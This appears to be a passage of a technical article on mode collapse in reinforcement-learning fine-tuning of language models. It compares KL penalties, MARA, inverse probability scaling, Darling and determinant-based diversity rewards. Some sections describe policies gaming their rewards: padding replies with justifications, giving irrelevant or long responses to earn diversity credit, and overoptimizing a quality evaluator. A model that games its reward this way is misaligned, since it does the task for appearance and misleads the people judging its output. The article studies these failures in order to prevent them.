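A discriminator that is perfect when frozen can fail to detect later changes in the generator, whereas a perfect reward model would still rank responses correctly after any amount of drift. At equilibrium, the discriminator outputs 1/2 in all cases, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes for imitation learning. If its training stops there, with the data and the generator both split evenly between A and B, it will still output 1/2 for both after the generator drifts to 90% A.

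The flat discriminator gives the generator no gradient, so the drift would have to come from something else, such as a second reward. The formula also doesn't guarantee a score of 1/2 for outputs that are absent from the data and that the generator never produces, so a real network could still have exploitable errors there.

The discriminator of Finn and colleagues avoids the problem. Its learned part stores how common A and B are in the data, and it takes the generator's current probabilities as an input. After the drift, it would output 0.36 for A and 0.83 for B without further training. So an evaluator with frozen weights can detect a loss of variety if its score depends on what the model currently produces.

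### How an accurate reward narrows the output

Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* describes KL-penalised training as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On this view, maximising reward without the penalty is the wrong objective for a language model because it collapses the model's distribution.

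But the penalty leaves very little variety when β is small. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 22,000. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that at β = 0.001, which it describes as common, a gap of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³. Once a policy has reached this optimum, better optimisation can't restore its variety.

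*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its reasoning is that if the reference model gives every response some probability, so does the best policy. The mathematics is right, but a response with nonzero probability may still almost never appear. At odds of 22,000 to 1, a user who drew 1,000 responses would have about a 4% chance of seeing the rarer one. If collapse means giving too little probability to good outputs, the KL penalty doesn't rule it out.

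Many mathematics tasks, by contrast, give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. Because the rewards are equal, they cancel out of the odds between two correct answers, which stay the same as in the reference model. If one correct solution was 15 times as likely as another, it remains 15 times as likely at every value of the penalty coefficient β.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a small language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the original model had favoured. The theory predicts less collapse than this, because the optimum should have kept the original odds. Unless the original model almost never produced 2, part of the collapse must come from the training process. Chance imbalances among the sampled answers may have grown from one update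 to the next.

Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward. It picks a good response z that is common under the reference model, and gives every response above a quality threshold the reward

r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

If y is ten times rarer than z and β is 0.1, y receives 0.23 more than z. This bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference for z, so the best policy produces all good responses equally often. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs came close to an even split.

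On open-ended chat prompts, the better version of MARA produced an average of 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 for GRPO. But it scored no higher than GRPO on a measure of diversity in meaning, and both scored below the original model. Removing the reference model's preference among good answers evidently doesn't guarantee that they will differ much in meaning.

### Does the direction of the KL penalty matter?

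The usual penalty is reverse KL, KL(policy‖reference). Many researchers associate reverse KL with picking a few modes and forward KL, KL(reference‖policy), with covering them all. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse of reasoning models to reverse KL and instead trains the policy to match a target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued that the association holds mainly for models too limited to represent the target. For a flexible model, they argued, whether the target has several modes matters more than the direction of the KL.

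Switching the direction of the KL penalty at a given β can change that target considerably. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards differ by 1, and β is 0.1. By GX-Chen and colleagues' formulas, the worse response keeps a probability of about 5% with forward KL and 0.005% with reverse KL. When the rewards are equal, however, both directions leave the reference model's odds unchanged. The revised abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* more cautiously describes the penalty's role as "more nuanced" than producing narrow or broad coverage.

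*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the blame on expected reward itself. A KL penalty only pushes back against the pressure to collapse, so developers have to tune it carefully. The paper's alternative is to divide the reward for each outcome by the policy's current probability of producing it:

r(o) / p(o)

If two outcomes have equal rewards and the policy produces one more often than the other, the rarer one now earns more. This pressure stops when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

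Inverse probability scaling divides an outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, which a reward model alone does not take into account. The result has the same form as the odds from an optimal discriminator, p_data/p_G, with the reward in place of p_data. The drawback is that many mediocre outcomes can crowd out a good one. A thousand outcomes with a reward of 0.1 would together receive 100 times the probability of a single outcome with a reward of 1.

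### Typical text and prompts that recover variety

Human preferences may narrow the output further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favour familiar text, and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

A positive α means that if two responses are equally good, the one more typical of the reference model receives a higher reward. The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of responses with equal ratings for correctness. In these pairs, the more typical response tended to receive a higher rating for helpfulness, and the estimate was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality.

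With this reward, the optimal policy raises the reference model's odds between two equally good responses to the power 1 + α/β, instead of leaving them unchanged. If α equals β, odds of 10 to 1 become 100 to 1. The estimate of 0.57 can't go directly into this formula, because it is based on the likelihood per token and the formula uses the likelihood of the whole response.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that even a perfect reward model could cause collapse, where "perfect" means that it reproduces the raters' judgements, including their bias. If that bias is a mistake about quality, the evaluator has learned an error from its labels, and the case is closer to overoptimization than the equal-reward case is. Typical text may also often be clearer, so part of α may reflect real helpfulness.

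Zhang and colleagues' remedy, which needs no training, is to ask the model for five responses with a probability for each instead of a single response. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. When they asked directly for the name of a US state, models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. But the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out for all 50 states were close to the states' frequencies in a collection of web text.

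A language model can still represent alternatives that it rarely produces when asked for one answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and traces the failure to instruction tuning. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found that the same stock words, openings and rhymes kept recurring in about 1.1 million poems by 16 models, but that unusual poems still appeared occasionally. An ordinary GAN takes no prompt, so a user cannot ask a collapsed generator for its missing modes.

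Several stages of training can reduce variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu, which found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training with DPO lowered it. For between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the answers given after alignment all had the same meaning. This range calls for some caution because factual questions often have only one correct answer.

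Models can lose variety without being trained on a reward. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), researchers fitted 10,000 small models to samples from each artificial language, whose true probabilities they knew. At most sample sizes, the models were less varied than the language. The models started from a concentrated distribution, which according to the paper is a poor imitation of pretraining from scratch, so the result shows a possible cause but not how much it contributes in large models.

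### Which GAN remedies carry over?

Most remedies for mode collapse rely on a discriminator that changes along with the generator. They do little for a policy with a frozen reward model:

| GAN remedy | Use with a frozen reward model |
|---|---|
| Unrolling | None, because the reward model has no future updates to simulate |
| Replaying old samples | None, unless developers resume training the reward model |
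| Limiting the evaluator's slope | Little direct use for text, because the policy doesn't follow the slope |
| Judging several samples together | Possible, by rewarding a set of responses |

Replay carries over to co-trained evaluators. Damani and colleagues mix older outputs into their discriminator's training data, and update the discriminator only when its accuracy falls below a threshold. Replay doesn't always work, though. Pfau and Vinyals tried it in GANs and couldn't get correct samples even for simple distributions.

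They were more hopeful about minibatch discrimination. They compared it with the entropy bonuses of reinforcement learning and suggested that a version for policies could encourage exploration where entropy is hard to compute. Set-level rewards for language models now do something similar, and they add little computation because algorithms such as GRPO already draw several responses to each prompt.

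### Rewarding quality and difference together

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced a method called Darling. A trained classifier decides whether each pair of responses means the same thing. A response's diversity is the share of the other responses that differ from it, and its reward is

quality × diversity

Suppose two of four jokes make the same pun and the other two are unique. The repeated jokes each have a diversity of 2/3, and the unique ones have a diversity of 1. A repeated joke with a quality of 0.9 then earns 0.6, less than the 0.7 that a unique joke with a quality of 0.7 earns.

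This changes the best policy even though the evaluators stay fixed. For example, a large group might contain two kinds of answer, with qualities of 1 and 0.8. The better kind earns less diversity credit as the policy gives it more often. Without a KL penalty, the two kinds earn equal rewards when the better one has a probability of 56%. If the reward were based on quality alone, with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the better kind would have a probability of 88%.

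Li and colleagues trained two Llama models. The table shows how often each model's answers beat a baseline's, with GPT-4o as judge and a correction for length, and how many distinct answers it gave on NoveltyBench, a test of variety:

| Model | Training | Win rate (%) | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | None | 31.9 | 5.28 |
| | GRPO, quality only | 48.7 | 2.08 |
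| | Darling | 55.2 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | None | 44.6 | 2.95 |
| | GRPO, quality only | 73.3 | 2.31 |
| | Darling | 80.4 | 4.26 |

Training for quality alone removed more than half of the smaller model's variety, and Darling restored it while raising quality further. The evidence on variety is not fully independent, because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier. The gain in quality doesn't depend on that classifier. But the diversity reward may not account for all of the improvement, because Darling also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

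Another risk is that a policy will learn to vary its explanations because that is easier than finding new suggestions. After training with Darling, the larger model answered the wallet question with Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. The user had asked for a single suggestion without the reasoning, yet every reply included a long justification. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy replies as meaningfully different because their reasons differ.

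### When diversity becomes the thing to exploit

The choice of diversity measure matters because the policy optimises that too. Average distance between responses can reward two tight clusters over an even spread. Four responses at positions 0, 0, 1 and 1 on a line have an average distance of 0.67, while four evenly spaced from 0 to 1 have an average of 0.56. The standard deviation layer in image GANs has a similar weakness. Darling's measure avoids it because its classifier's output is yes or no, so responses get no extra credit for being far apart.

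Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, use a determinant instead. They represent the meaning of each response as a vector of length 1 and put the similarities between all the vectors into a matrix. For two responses with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 1 for unrelated responses and 0 for identical ones. In a larger set, a single duplicate makes the determinant zero, however different the other responses are. The reward uses the determinant's logarithm, which would be negative infinity at zero, so they first add 1 to each diagonal entry of the matrix.

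They compared the measures by sampling 100 city recommendations from each model. A model trained on quality alone kept recommending the same city. The model trained with average distance mostly recommended two cities, as the example on the line would suggest, and the model trained with the determinant recommended the widest range.

A better measure of difference still doesn't measure relevance. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) warns that a policy can exploit a diversity reward with irrelevant, malformed or needlessly long responses. Its method gives diversity credit only to responses above a quality threshold set for each prompt. It then scores each response by its distance from the nearest other response, so one outlier can't raise the scores of a group of near-copies. It also penalizes known ways of exploiting the reward. The quality threshold is only as reliable as the evaluator that judges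 quality, so the policy can still overoptimize against that evaluator.

In set reinforcement learning, as *SPIRAL* (2026) describes it, all responses in a set share one reward, so a repetitive response can benefit from being in a varied set. *SPIRAL* reduces this problem by averaging the rewards of the many smaller sets that contain each response. *SetPO* (2026) instead estimates how much each response contributes to the set's diversity and adds a weighted version of that estimate to the response's advantage. The weight sets the trade-off between diversity and quality.

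A policy can also put a whole set of answers into one output. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), the model writes several answers at once, and the reward counts how many belong to a list of correct ones. A separate reward for format discourages duplicates. Even a policy that always gives the same output can then cover every correct answer. The method needs a complete list of correct answers, which rarely exists for jokes, stories or advice.
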